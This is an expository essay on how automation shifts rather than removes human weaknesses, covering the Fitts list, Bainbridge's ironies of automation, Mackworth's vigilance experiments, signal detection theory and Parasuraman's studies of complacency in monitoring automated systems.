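# How automation changes human weaknesses instead of removing them

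## The claim and where it comes from

Automation is the use of a machine or program to do all or part of a task that a person did or could do. An autopilot holds an aircraft's heading, a controller in a chemical plant keeps a vessel at a set temperature, and a navigation app picks a route. The usual argument for automation is that people tire, react slowly, forget steps and make arithmetic mistakes, so using a machine that does none of these things seems to remove these weaknesses.

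Psychologists who study people working with automated machines have long argued that automation usually changes the form of a human weakness and seldom removes it. In most cases, someone still has to start the machine, watch it and step in when it fails. That person, called the operator whether they run a system by hand or oversee it, now has a different job, with different ways to go wrong. The claim is consistent with automation improving the overall result.

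### The Fitts list

In 1950 the US Air Navigation Development Board paid for a working group of ten psychologists, led by Paul Fitts of Ohio State University, to plan research for a new air traffic control system. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (1951), Fitts, Henneman and colleagues asked which of the system's functions should go to people and which to machines. They noted that a decision to build a machine for some operation usually implies an earlier decision that the machine can do it better, faster or more reliably than a person, but engineers had few rules for deciding that. So the group drew up eleven general statements, which later writers call the Fitts list. The list below is slightly shortened from the version reproduced in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011).

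| People surpass the machines of 1951 in | The machines of 1951 surpass people in |
|---|---|
| Detecting very small amounts of light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly and then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling the relevant part when it matters | Deductive reasoning, including computation |
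| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Judgment | |

Taken literally, the list implies that each function should go to the person or the machine, whichever does it better. Engineers call this function allocation, and they nicknamed the list MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". Critics said the rule assumes the substitution view, which holds that a machine can replace a person in one function without changing the rest of the work. Sarter and colleagues called this view the "substitution myth" in 1997.

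It is doubtful that Fitts held that view. He and his colleagues urged great caution in assuming that people can monitor complex automatic machines and take over when the machines break down. They suggested that engineers consider the reverse, having machines monitor people and stop them from making dangerous mistakes. They presented the point as a hypothesis that might be tested by surveying power plants and military lookout posts. Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee that submitted the report, warned in his foreword that some readers might dispute it.

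### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge (1983) made the full argument three decades later in *Ironies of Automation*. She was a psychologist at University College London who studied process industries, where operators run a plant from a control room. She used "irony" to mean circumstances whose result is the direct opposite of what one might expect.

Bainbridge's argument starts with the designer, who may regard the operator as unreliable and inefficient and want to remove the operator from the system. But designers make mistakes too, and Bainbridge held that their mistakes can be a major source of operating problems. She gave no figures, explaining that people who had collected such data were reluctant to publish them because some kinds of error are recorded more readily than others and investigators may disagree about where an error began. This first step in the argument is plausible, but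 it is supported mainly by her own statement.

She next reasons, without relying on data, that a designer automates whatever he can and leaves the rest to the operator. The designer doesn't choose these remaining tasks because they suit a person, and may give little thought to supporting them. The operator has to monitor the automatic system and, when it goes wrong, either take over or call someone more experienced. Researchers now call this kind of work supervisory control, in which a person instructs, monitors and corrects a machine that does the task itself.

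The first problem arises when an operator has to take over from an automatic controller. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few adjustments, and the output settles quickly. A beginner overshoots, corrects and overshoots again, so the output swings around the target. The experienced operator is better at judging how much to adjust and when, but this skill fades without use. Later researchers set out to measure this loss in doctors and others. An expert who has spent a long time watching an automatic controller may have become a beginner again. Such an operator also has trouble telling whether a swinging output comes from a fault in the plant or a clumsy correction. Operators usually have to take over because something is already wrong. Bainbridge argued that they then need more skill and a lighter workload than average, but are likely to have the opposite.

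Knowledge of the plant decays in a similar way. People easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the results, so classroom theory alone is of little use. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of her day ran as well as they did because former manual operators supervised them, and that later generations would not have those skills. Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Manual operators might come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. They kept in mind mainly predictions and decisions they could use later, rather than readings. An operator who has to act on an alarm immediately has no time to form these predictions and decisions.

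Monitoring is harder than it sounds because it depends on vigilance, which means staying ready over a long period to detect rare and unpredictable signals. Bainbridge concluded from Norman Mackworth's experiments that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching for more than about half an hour when little happens on the display. An alarm can replace the watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making the operator keep a log is of limited help, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. The automatic controller can also hide a developing fault by correcting each small drift until the fault is too large for it to correct.

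Bainbridge called the operator's task of monitoring an automatic controller impossible. The plant has the controller because it does the job better than the operator. It can weigh more variables, against more exact criteria, than a person can follow in real time, so the operator cannot check its decisions one by one. The operator can only judge whether the outcome looks acceptable, and if the designer brought in the controller because human judgement was not good enough, that judgement is a poor standard for checking it.

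She was pessimistic about easy remedies. Operators can practise on simulators, but simulators cannot cover faults that nobody has thought of. Operators also train to follow written procedures, but these cannot cover every possibility either, and the operators' real job is to supply what is missing. Reliable systems give them less practice because they fail less often, so the most successful systems may need the most spending on training.

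This argument draws on other people's studies and on familiarity with real plants, and some of the studies Bainbridge cited count against it. Ephrath and Young found that people controlled a single loop better by hand, but that control in a complex cockpit simulator was better with an autopilot. Pilots in a study by Johannsen and Rouse reported planning less deeply under autopilot when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, but more deeply when the emergency was in the aircraft itself, apparently because the autopilot gave them time to think. Ephrath also reported a case in which computer aid made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer as well. The effect of automation therefore seems to depend a good deal on how busy the person is and on what has gone wrong. Bainbridge concluded only that automating does not *necessarily*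 remove the difficulties.

### New weaknesses for old

Bainbridge mostly describes what the operator loses, namely practice, knowledge and a feel for the process. Dekker and Woods (2002) argued more broadly in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra* that automation transforms human practice and forces people to adapt their skills and routines. They said that lists of what people and machines each do better cannot help the two coordinate, because such lists treat automation as a quantitative matter of who does what, while its real effects are qualitative. They also rejected the idea that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses, and proposed that designers ask instead how to make the two get along.

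In his 2005 book *Ten Questions About Human Error*, Dekker wrote that "capitalizing on some strength of computers does not replace a human weakness", a line de Winter and Dodou quote. He added that the change gives people new strengths and weaknesses, which often nobody foresaw. A fair example of a new strength comes from Johannsen and Rouse, whose pilots planned better in an aircraft emergency because the autopilot was flying.

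Automating a tiring task can replace fatigue with inattention. A machine can repeat a long sequence all night without getting worse at it, so there is no longer a risk that a tired person will do the task badly. But the operator watching the machine sees almost nothing happen all night, and may stop paying attention and miss one of its rare mistakes. The more reliable the machine is, the longer the operator has to wait for a mistake.

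### The parametrisation gap

Another weakness arises from what the machine lacks. A world parameter is a fact about the situation that affects which action is right, such as a sensor's true reading or a local rule. Automation can act only on the parameters it has, and a small piece of formalism makes the limit plain. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, describe a machine or program as a finite automaton:

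A = (We, O, S, λ, δ)

The set of inputs is I, the set of outputs is O, and the set of internal states is S. The rule λ: S × I → S determines the next state from the present state and the input, and δ: S × I → O determines the next output from the same two things. Hollnagel and Dekker point out that a person has to respond in categories of input the machine can recognise to get the right output.

Suppose two situations call for different actions, but nothing in We corresponds to the fact that distinguishes them. Under this definition, the machine receives the same input in both. If it starts from the same state, it also produces the same output, which is wrong in at least one of the situations. More speed or reliability would not help, because the machine has followed its rules correctly each time.

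The parametrisation gap is the difference between the world parameters a task needs and those the automation has, and a person has to fill it. For example, a driver hires a removal van 3.2 metres high and follows the navigation app on her phone. The quickest route passes under a railway bridge with 2.9 metres of clearance. The app plans routes for cars, so it sends her the same way it would send her in her own hatchback.

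She has to do three things to avoid hitting the bridge. First, she must notice that height matters today and that the app doesn't have the van's height, which is difficult because the screen looks the same as on every other trip. Second, she must know the height herself, and she may well not know it even if she thinks of the bridge. Third, she needs a way to enter it. If the app has no field for vehicle height, she has to use a workaround, such as adding a false stop to change the route, or ignore the directions altogether.

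Any one of these demands can be enough to make her fail, and each needs a different remedy. A warning about low bridges would help her notice, and a label in the cab would give her the number, but entering it requires a change to the software. Organisations turn most readily to training, which mainly helps with noticing.

People can also fill the gap so routinely that they come to see the extra work as normal. Hollnagel and Dekker recount a 1996 study in which Cook and Woods watched anaesthetic teams adapt to new technology for monitoring patients on cardiopulmonary bypass, where a machine does the work of the heart and lungs. Before each procedure, technicians plugged in the cables, labelled every channel, zeroed the transducers (the sensors that feed the display), assigned channels to a window with a fixed scale and called that window up. Only then could the team follow rapid changes in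 blood pressure. Staff came to call the result the "normal" screen, although they had to rebuild it every time. They noticed what was missing, knew the values and had a way to enter them, but doing so added work before every operation.

### What the defence of the list leaves standing

The Fitts list has persisted through sixty years of criticism, and de Winter and Dodou set out to explain why. They treat it as a scientific theory about which functions people automate, rather than as a method for designers, and judge it by six criteria that cognitive scientists apply to models: plausibility, explanatory adequacy, interpretability, simplicity, fit with observed data, and generality. In their view, the list captures the most important regularity of automation, which is that people automate a function when the machine surpasses the human at it and otherwise have little reason to. Real systems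 roughly match the list, with computers collecting data and running routine control while operators diagnose, plan and decide. De Winter and Dodou accept that theories of human-machine partnership offer broad insight, but say that these theories are hard to test and do not specify whether an engineer should automate a given function.

De Winter and Dodou also point out that Fitts and his colleagues anticipated much of the later criticism. In 1951 they wrote that a pilot who relies too much on the autopilot may lose some manual skill, that a controller cannot decide intelligently in an emergency without having understood the traffic for a short time beforehand, and that human tasks should be active ones. These are among the central points Bainbridge made thirty-two years later. De Winter and Dodou agree with an earlier remark that people cite the report far more often than they read it. Hollnagel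 and Dekker, for example, recently attributed to Fitts the complaint that "we have hardly attempted to improve the worker himself". The sentence is in Viteles's foreword, where he quotes an early nineteenth-century textbook of mechanics before describing the growing acceptance of a contrary principle, that machines should suit people.

The defence shows that Fitts was not naive, and it makes a fair case that the list roughly describes engineering practice. It gives much less support to the substitution view. De Winter and Dodou grant that the list does not model loss of skill, misplaced trust or the trouble people have taking back control. They also concede that some of the eleven statements were out of date by 2011, when machine learning had given computers a form of inductive reasoning. In 1962, Fitts himself called the effort to make a list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

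The omission follows from the list's design, which compares a person and a machine at functions both could perform. Bainbridge's ironies concern a job that exists only once the machine is running. Taken as a description, the list even supports her premise. If engineers automate whatever machines do better, the operator is left with the rest, whether or not a person can do it well.

Dekker and Woods are less convincing when they advise developers to stop asking which tasks should go to people and which to machines. Somebody still has to decide whether the aircraft gets an autopilot, and Lintern, whom de Winter and Dodou cite, objected that nobody who wants to work with engineers can drop the subject. The safer lesson is that whoever makes the decision should also ask what the operator's work will be like afterwards.

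Testing the claim in a particular case means asking which weakness the automation removed and which new one, if any, appeared. It also means comparing the harm each does, using counts of accidents or errors where they exist, because a new weakness may do less harm than the old one. If careful observers look for a new weakness and find none, the claim is wrong for that case.

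## Watching for rare signals: Mackworth's clock experiment

Bainbridge took her half-hour limit on watching from Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist who studied radar operators during the Second World War. Aircraft crews used radar to find submarines that they would not have seen with their own eyes. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a US National Research Council chapter about tank crews, radar observers on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay were well trained and highly motivated. Yet the longer they had been on watch, the more often they missed the small blips that marked German submarines, leaving the submarines free to attack Allied ships. The Royal Air Force asked Mackworth to study the problem, and he set out to find how long a radar operator's shift should be.

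Mackworth's test reproduced the tedium of the job but little else about it. In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes a six-inch pointer that moved round a plain white face, one step every second. Occasionally the pointer jumped twice the usual distance, and the person watching had to press a key. In the main session, the watcher sat alone for two hours. Noyes reports that the participants were British military personnel and considers the experiment a milestone in the study of supervisory control.

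Accounts differ on how rare the double jumps were. Shalev gives 12 in 20 minutes, or one move in a hundred. PsyToolkit, a website with a computer version of the test, gives just over half a per cent of moves, or about 12 in half an hour. Both figures could be right, because some gaps between signals were much longer than others. On average, a watcher saw between 100 and 150 ordinary jumps for each double one.

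Another British psychologist, Broadbent (1957), reports that performance was considerably better in the first half hour than in any of the other three half hours. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that detections fell by about 10 per cent after 30 minutes, then declined more slowly over the rest of the two hours. Psychologists call a fall in detections or a slowing of responses during a watch the vigilance decrement. In many later experiments the decline was complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

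Mackworth found the same pattern with a simulated radar screen and with a listening task in which people heard regular bursts of tone and had to report the rare longer ones. When the air force learned of these results, its records of submarine detections turned out to show a similar rapid drop after the start of a watch. These records come from the real job, but they are weaker evidence than the clock experiment because Broadbent gives no figures for them and time on watch in an aircraft also causes ordinary tiredness.

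### What kept people watching

Mackworth also looked for ways to prevent the decline. When two men alternated half-hour watches, performance stayed roughly level, so whatever causes the decline disappears quickly with rest. Watchers also kept up their performance for the full two hours when a loudspeaker announced after each signal whether they had caught or missed it. Benzedrine, an amphetamine, had the same effect, while dummy tablets did nothing.

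Urging people to do better or stay alert had mixed results. In one condition, the watcher knew that a telephone message might come, and after an hour a caller asked him to do even better. Detections returned to their original level, then fell again over the next half hour. Shalev adds that waiting for the call made performance worse overall. In another condition, Mackworth gave people a second display with an aircraft crossing a map and told them to be especially alert when it reached a danger zone. Their performance declined as much as that of people who had no such warning.

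Shalev concludes that people cannot maintain their performance over long periods. That seems too strong, since the people who received feedback maintained theirs for two hours. But feedback is hard to provide on a real watch, because nobody can tell a radar operator that he has just missed a submarine without already knowing it is there. Rest breaks are much easier to provide, because they only require a second person.

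The decline also depends on the task. D. C. Fraser found no decline when he used the clock to study the angle of the display, and he guessed that this was because he was in the room. He tested this by having people watch circles on a screen and report the occasional one of unusual size. They did much better when he stayed. With the same circles, he found the usual decline when each one was visible for a second, but none when it was visible for more than two. Broadbent had people watch twenty dials for a dangerous reading that stayed until they responded, and they were no slower at the end than at the beginning. However, signals on Mackworth's simulated radar lasted four seconds and people still missed more of them as time went on, perhaps because they had to search the whole screen.

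Performance can stay steady and still be poor. In Elliott's listening experiments, people's performance did not decline during a session, but throughout it they needed much louder sounds than someone expecting a signal. When Baker spaced signals fairly evenly on a simulated radar screen, watchers did not miss more of them as time passed, although contacts under their chairs recorded increasing fidgeting. Half an hour is therefore a reasonable warning threshold when signals are brief, faint and irregularly timed, but it is not a general limit on human attention, and people can still watch poorly in shorter sessions.

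### Sensitivity and criterion

A watcher who doesn't press the key may have failed to see the double jump, or he may have thought he saw something but felt too unsure to respond. Both count as misses, and in the early 1960s psychologists began using signal detection theory to tell them apart.

The theory assumes that each event gives the watcher some evidence that a signal is present. The amount varies and tends to be larger for signals than for ordinary events, but the two distributions overlap. The watcher reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold called the response criterion. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the averages of the two distributions, and measures how well the watcher can tell signals from ordinary events.

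A researcher can estimate sensitivity and criterion from two proportions. Hits are the share of signals that the person reports, and false alarms are the share of ordinary events that the person wrongly reports as signals. Then

d' = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −[z(hits) + z(false alarms)] / 2

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(85%) is about 1.04 and z(1%) is about −2.33. The formulas assume that both distributions are normal and equally spread. A value of c above zero means that the person is reluctant to report signals, and a higher value means more reluctance.

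Suppose a watcher's hits fall from 85% to 73% during a watch. (The numbers are invented.) What this means depends on the false alarms.

| | Hits | False alarms | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 85% | 1% | 3.36 | 0.65 |
| Later, if false alarms also fall | 73% | 0.4% | 3.27 | 1.02 |
| Later, if false alarms stay at 1% | 73% | 1% | 2.94 | 0.86 |

If false alarms fall to 0.4%, d' barely moves. The watcher can still tell the two kinds of jump apart almost as well as before, but now wants more evidence before pressing the key. If false alarms stay at 1%, d' falls clearly, so the watcher has become worse at telling them apart. (In that case c rises too, because it measures the distance from the midpoint between the two distributions, and the midpoint has moved.)

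The distinction affects how to fix the problem. A clearer display makes signals easier to tell apart, but if the watcher's criterion is too strict, it may work better to change how often they expect a signal or the consequences of a false alarm.

The answer can depend on very few key presses. Half an hour of the clock test has nearly 1,800 ordinary jumps, so a fall in the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.4% means a fall from about 18 false alarms to about 7. In a shorter experiment with 200 ordinary events, it would mean a fall from two to one or none. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, point to a related problem. If people make almost no false alarms at the start, the number has no room to fall. A stricter criterion then lowers only the hits, which looks exactly like a loss of sensitivity.

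### The dispute over sensitivity

Since researchers began measuring sensitivity and the criterion, they have disagreed about which one changes. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace the conflict to two studies from 1963. Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded that the criterion becomes stricter while sensitivity stays the same, although the people in their study did not show the usual fall in hits. Jane Mackworth and Taylor had people watch for a brief pause in a smoothly moving clock hand, and found that sensitivity (d') fell.

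Raja Parasuraman proposed in 1979 that both could be right, for different tasks. In one of his experiments, people listened to sounds that came 15 or 30 times a minute. Some had to notice a tone hidden in a burst of noise, which they could judge from that sound alone. Others had to notice when a tone was slightly louder than usual, which meant remembering the usual loudness. The criterion grew stricter in every group. Sensitivity fell only in the group that relied on memory at the fast rate.

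In 1995 See and colleagues pooled 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992, covering 138 experimental conditions. They found that sensitivity fell in the large majority of these conditions, including many where Parasuraman's rule predicted no fall. However, their result depends on the measurements they pooled, and those are open to the problem that Skinner and Giesbrecht describe.

Thomson, Besner and Smilek made that objection forcefully in 2016. They argued that the vigilance tasks of recent decades are so short or so easy that false alarms are already close to zero, so researchers have been mistaking a stricter criterion for lost sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate describe the experiment that Thomson's team ran to show this. People read words and responded whenever one named a four-legged animal. For one group, all the other words were everyday objects. For the other group, some were animals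 without four legs, which served as lures and drew more false alarms. When the researchers counted all the non-target words, both groups seemed to lose sensitivity. When they compared only the targets with the lures, the criterion still became stricter but sensitivity did not fall.

The experiment shows convincingly that the way sensitivity is calculated can produce an apparent loss, but not that it explains every reported loss. Fraulini and colleagues disputed the theory and the methods in a published reply. Klein and Feltmate agree with them that Thomson and his co-authors ignored large parts of the literature, and call a wholesale rejection of sensitivity loss "certainly unwarranted".

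The watcher may also have stopped paying attention for part of the time. Someone who is daydreaming reports nothing, so both hits and false alarms fall. Suppose the invented watcher above, with 85% hits and 1% false alarms, daydreams for a seventh of the watch. His hits fall to 73% and his false alarms to just under 0.9%. The formulas then give a d' of about 3.0 and a c of about 0.9, as though he had become both less sensitive and more cautious, even though neither has changed during the time he is paying attention.

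McCarley and Yamani (2021) separated these possibilities by varying the strength of the signal and plotting how often people reported it. A loss of sensitivity makes the curve rise less steeply from weak signals to strong ones. A stricter criterion shifts the whole curve, so that people need a stronger signal before they respond. Lapses of attention lower the top of the curve, because someone who isn't attending misses even an obvious signal. McCarley and Yamani compared early with late performance and found good evidence for all three changes. Other researchers later applied the method to a large dataset from a different task. An earlier analysis of that data had found a clear loss of sensitivity, but this time the evidence pointed to lapses instead.

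So a stricter criterion is the best-supported part of the decrement, and lapses probably explain some of what earlier researchers counted as lost sensitivity. It is uncertain how much true loss remains, and many experiments cannot help settle it. The 2025 review *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* argues that researchers still rely too heavily on hit rates, accuracy and simple reaction times. Skinner and Giesbrecht recommend a task in which pictures appear for 800 milliseconds each and people respond to the one in ten that stays for 1,120. Performance declines within about three minutes, so a researcher can produce the decline many times in one session and collect more errors to analyse. But false alarms are rare in this task as well. They plan to encourage people to respond more freely, which nobody had yet reported trying with this task.

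### Why performance declines

Signal detection theory describes the decline without explaining it. One explanation for the stricter criterion is that people learn how rare the signals are. Craig's analysis of 30 published studies, reported by Klein and Feltmate, suggested that people start a watch expecting more signals than they will get, then respond less often until their response rate roughly matches the real signal rate. On this view, part of the decrement is a sensible adjustment. This does not easily explain the effect of Mackworth's rest breaks, though, since a person who has learned that signals are rare will presumably still know it half an hour later.

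Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews argued in 2008 that watching is hard, stressful mental work because it uses up limited mental resources faster than people can restore them. Several findings in *Vigilance and Target Detection* fit this account. Performance declines more steeply when ordinary events come faster, even if the proportion of signals stays the same. It is also worse when events come at irregular times, so that people cannot rest between them. When Jerison gave people three displays to watch at once, their performance declined from the first signal.

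The effect of Mackworth's telephone call is harder to explain this way. After an hour of watching, a short message asking for more effort brought performance back to its starting level, which would be surprising if the watcher had run out of something that only rest can restore. A defender of the theory could answer that the watcher still had a reserve, and that the quick relapse shows how small it was. But allowing for hidden reserves makes the theory difficult to test.

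An older view, which still has supporters, is that watching gives people too little to do and their minds wander. This accounts well for the effects of the telephone call and of Fraser's presence in the room, since both interrupted the monotony. Loeb and colleagues found that making a task slightly more demanding reduced the decline, but increasing the demand further brought it back. Whittenburg, Ross and Andrews kept people busy on the clock test by giving them two keys, one for double jumps and one for ordinary jumps, so they pressed a key every second, but their performance still declined. Pressing a key every second may also be monotonous, so this result is stronger evidence against idleness as the cause than against boredom.

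Another explanation is that the decline is partly a choice, though not necessarily a conscious one. Attention given to the clock cannot go to anything else, such as planning the evening. As an uneventful watch goes on, these alternatives seem more valuable, and the watcher gives the clock less attention. This would explain why performance can recover so suddenly, and why feedback helps, since it gives the watcher a small reward for each success. The danger zone result is harder to explain this way. Telling people that a particular stretch mattered more should have made the clock more worth watching, yet they did no better.

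Klein and Feltmate think the decline usually has several causes at once, in proportions that depend on the task. The evidence supports them, but it does not show which cause matters most in a given job. They also report that jumping spiders show a decline much like the human one, and that caffeine reduces it. This suggests that at least part of the effect may not depend on anything peculiar to human boredom.

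### From the laboratory to real jobs

Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026), in *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, argue that employers and designers still expect people to watch for longer than they can. They cite a recent review that found that performance declined within 5 to 15 minutes in military, healthcare, nuclear, air traffic control and lifeguarding work. Lifeguards' performance declined after as little as five minutes of continuous watching, and experience changed the size of the decline but did not eliminate it. They suggest that attention may have a biological limit that training and motivation cannot raise very far. They also note that there is no agreed standard for how long anyone should monitor continuously.

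Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Sharpe and colleagues report effect sizes often above 0.70 on partial eta squared, and read them as showing that time on task alone explains most of the variation in performance. But in studies that test the same people repeatedly, this measure leaves out stable differences between people, so it can be large even when those differences explain more of the variation than time on task does. Sharpe and colleagues also cite radiologists after overnight shifts and sailors who slept badly, but those people were short of sleep, which is a separate problem from a long watch. They acknowledge, too, that caffeine and the drug modafinil can substantially reduce the decrement. Shorter watches still make sense without a fixed ceiling, because performance usually falls during a watch and rest usually restores it.

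Skilled workers may also decline less than laboratory volunteers. Fisk and Schneider gave people several hundred practice trials, until they could recognise certain targets almost automatically, and found no decline in detecting those targets. Performance still declined as usual on tasks that needed deliberate effort. Sharpe and colleagues accept that experienced operators can sometimes compensate by using their knowledge of the situation. However, the wartime radar observers were also trained.

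The changes researchers make to measure the decrement also make the task less like a real watch. Researchers need a fair number of false alarms to apply signal detection theory, but careful watchers rarely produce them. Klein and Feltmate recall that the psychologist Don Norman suggested changing the experiments so that people would make more false alarms. Another psychologist, Harry Jerison, objected that this might remove the features that made the clock test worth studying. Both had a point, and the field has never fully resolved the disagreement.

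Airport baggage screening differs considerably from Mackworth's clock test. A screener looks at an X-ray image of each bag and decides whether to let it through. Unlike the clock's signal, the image does not vanish after a second, and in Broadbent's and Fraser's experiments people kept up their performance when signals stayed in view. Deciding about every bag is also more active work than watching the clock. Time on watch may therefore matter less for a screener than for a radar observer, at least when the queue is short enough for her to take as long as she needs.

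Her larger problem is that almost no bag contains a weapon. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching images miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. This rare-target effect is separate from the vigilance decrement because it depends on how often targets appear, not how long the person has been watching, so a screener who has just returned from a break is still prone to it.

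Baddeley and Colquhoun had found something similar in 1969. They showed people a row of six discs every two seconds and asked them to report when one was slightly larger than the rest. The share of rows with a larger disc ranged from 2% to 36% between groups. Groups shown more targets caught a larger share of them but also made more false alarms, as a lower criterion would produce. When targets are rare, people come to demand more evidence before reporting one.

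Airports use a remedy based on this, called threat image projection. Software adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of an ordinary passenger's bag, then shows the screener whether she caught it. Suppose one bag in 1,000 holds a real weapon and a screener stops bags about as often as she expects to find one, although real screeners stop far more. She would stop about one bag in 1,000. With 20 artificial weapons added, she would stop about 21, and she would be more likely to look twice at a doubtful shape. Because the software records which weapons it added, it can also provide the feedback that Mackworth's loudspeaker gave and that people on a real watch normally lack.

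Laboratory results give some reason to expect this to work. In later versions of the clock test, extra signals reduced the decline when they resembled the real ones but made no difference when they looked quite different. *Vigilance and Target Detection* also reports several studies in which people who trained with frequent signals later did better than people who trained with rare ones, even when signals became rare for both groups. A short period with many artificial images might therefore help for some time afterwards.

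The remedy also makes screeners stop more harmless bags, because it lowers their criterion. Its effect on safety is hard to measure, because an airport can count the artificial weapons its screeners miss but usually doesn't learn about real ones that get through. The artificial images also have to resemble real threats, so somebody must have thought of those threats beforehand. A screener who has become very good at spotting the guns and knives in the software's library may be no better at noticing something that isn't in it.

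## Monitoring a machine that almost never fails

A baggage screener looks for weapons herself, but in many other jobs a machine looks for problems and a person has to notice when it misses one. A pilot flies the aircraft while a warning system monitors the engines, and he steps in only if the system misses a fault. Unlike Mackworth's watchers, who stared at one dull display, he has plenty of other work, and the danger is that he hardly looks at the engine gauges.

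### The engine display experiments

Raja Parasuraman, who had earlier studied the vigilance decrement, tried to measure this danger with colleagues at the Catholic University of America. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) describes two experiments with 40 people in all. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives a fuller account of what appears to be the first experiment.

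Twenty-four adults used a computer simulation of part of a pilot's work. In one window, they used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre. In another, they pumped fuel between tanks to keep the two main tanks at a set level. A third window showed four gauges for temperature and pressure. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, the pointer on one gauge moved from its normal position. Usually the automation caught this fault, turned on a red light and corrected it within four seconds. When the automation missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press the right key.

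For one group, the automation's reliability stayed constant. It caught 14 of every 16 faults for half of these people and 9 of every 16 for the other half. For a second group, it switched between these two levels every ten minutes. On average, both groups had the same number of faults left to catch. The researchers told everyone to focus on the joystick and the fuel, but warned them that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

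In the first ten minutes, the two groups did not differ significantly in how many of the faults that the automation missed they caught. In every later ten-minute block, the people with variable automation caught significantly more, and after the fourth block they caught over 80%. The people with constant automation continued to catch few. Yet both groups had detected faults at similar, high rates when they practised the task by hand. They also did equally well with the joystick and the fuel, so the variable group had not monitored better by neglecting its other work.

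In the second experiment, watching the gauges was people's only task. They caught the automation's failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. So the people in the first experiment could presumably see the faults, but missed them because they had other things to do.

The researchers explained the difference between the groups with an idea from the psychologist Ellen Langer. When people first encounter a device, they form a view of it, and they stop questioning that view if the device keeps behaving in the same way. People never settle on a view of automation if its reliability keeps changing.

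The *level* of reliability made no significant difference to how well people monitored the automation. People whose automation missed seven faults every ten minutes did about as badly as people whose automation missed two. This is some evidence against the claim that monitoring gets worse as machines get better. But the subgroups were small, so the experiment could easily have failed to detect a moderate difference. Even the better automation missed one fault in eight, so the experiment didn't test a machine that almost never fails.

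For the last 20 minutes the researchers switched the automation off, so people had to catch all the faults themselves. The constant group improved but never matched the variable group. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that complacency could do similar harm after a total breakdown even if the automation had been 99% to 100% reliable. They did not test automation that reliable, though a later experiment came closer.

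### One failure in half an hour

Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, had people monitor automation that failed only once in a 30-minute session. Some watched a simple display, some watched a complex one, and some watched the complex display while doing other tasks. People who had the simple display or other tasks were more likely to catch the failure if it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. Those who had only the complex display did equally well in both periods.

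The decline on the simple display resembles the one Mackworth found. A complex display may hold people's attention better as long as they have nothing else to attend to, which would fit the good performance in the second 1993 experiment.

The result also shows that people can become poor monitors without a long run of failures. The design cannot separate tiredness or boredom from growing trust as the cause, because someone who meets the failure late has both worked longer and watched the automation work perfectly for longer. Each person had only one chance to detect a failure, so the researchers could count how many people caught it but could not measure anyone's sensitivity or criterion.

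### The arithmetic of rare failures

In most real jobs, failures are much further apart than half an hour. Suppose a checker reviews 200 insurance claims a day that a machine has processed. If the machine gets one claim in 1,000 wrong, she encounters an error every 5 working days on average, which is often enough to remember what one looks like. At one error in 100,000 claims, she encounters one every 500 working days, or about every two years.

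Errors do not arrive evenly, so some checkers wait much longer. In a year of 250 working days she checks 50,000 claims. The chance that all of them are correct is

0.99999^50,000 ≈ 0.61

so about six checkers in ten would finish their first year without seeing a single example of what they are there to find.

She also has no good way to learn how reliable the machine is. After *n* correct items in a row, she can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. After a perfect year, that limit is about one in 17,000. If the machine had become five times worse, from one error in 100,000 to one in 20,000, she could still have had a perfect year.

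None of this means that the more reliable machine is a bad bargain. The number of errors that get past her each day is

items per day × machine's error rate × share of errors she misses

and a large enough improvement in the machine outweighs any decline in the checker.

| Machine's error rate | Share the checker misses | She meets an error every | An error gets through every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 5 days | 50 days |
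| 1 in 2,000 | 30% | 10 days | 33 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 500 days | 556 days |

With the best machine the checker is nearly useless, but errors get through about eleven times less often than with the first. In the middle row, the machine makes half as many errors as the first, but the checker misses three times the share of them, so more errors get through. Experiments would need to test whether real checkers decline that fast. An organisation that counts only the machine's errors would not notice if they did.

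The table also gives every error the same weight. If the better machine mainly avoids small errors and the few that remain are serious, the comparison could come out differently. An organisation that relies on the checker to catch 90% of errors, as she did with the old machine, will badly overestimate how much protection she adds to the new one.

### The dispute over complacency

Aircraft incident investigators called inattentive pilots complacent long before these experiments. A 1976 manual for coding reports to NASA's aviation safety system defined complacency as self-satisfaction that may reduce vigilance because the person assumes without justification that all is well. Parasuraman and colleagues wrote in 1992 that the term "remains poorly defined", but believed they had produced the first experimental evidence of its effects on performance.

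Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that checking a reliable machine only rarely can be the best strategy. Someone with several things to watch cannot look at them all at once, and has good reason to look least often at whatever seldom fails. On this view, missing a failure does not prove that the person monitored badly.

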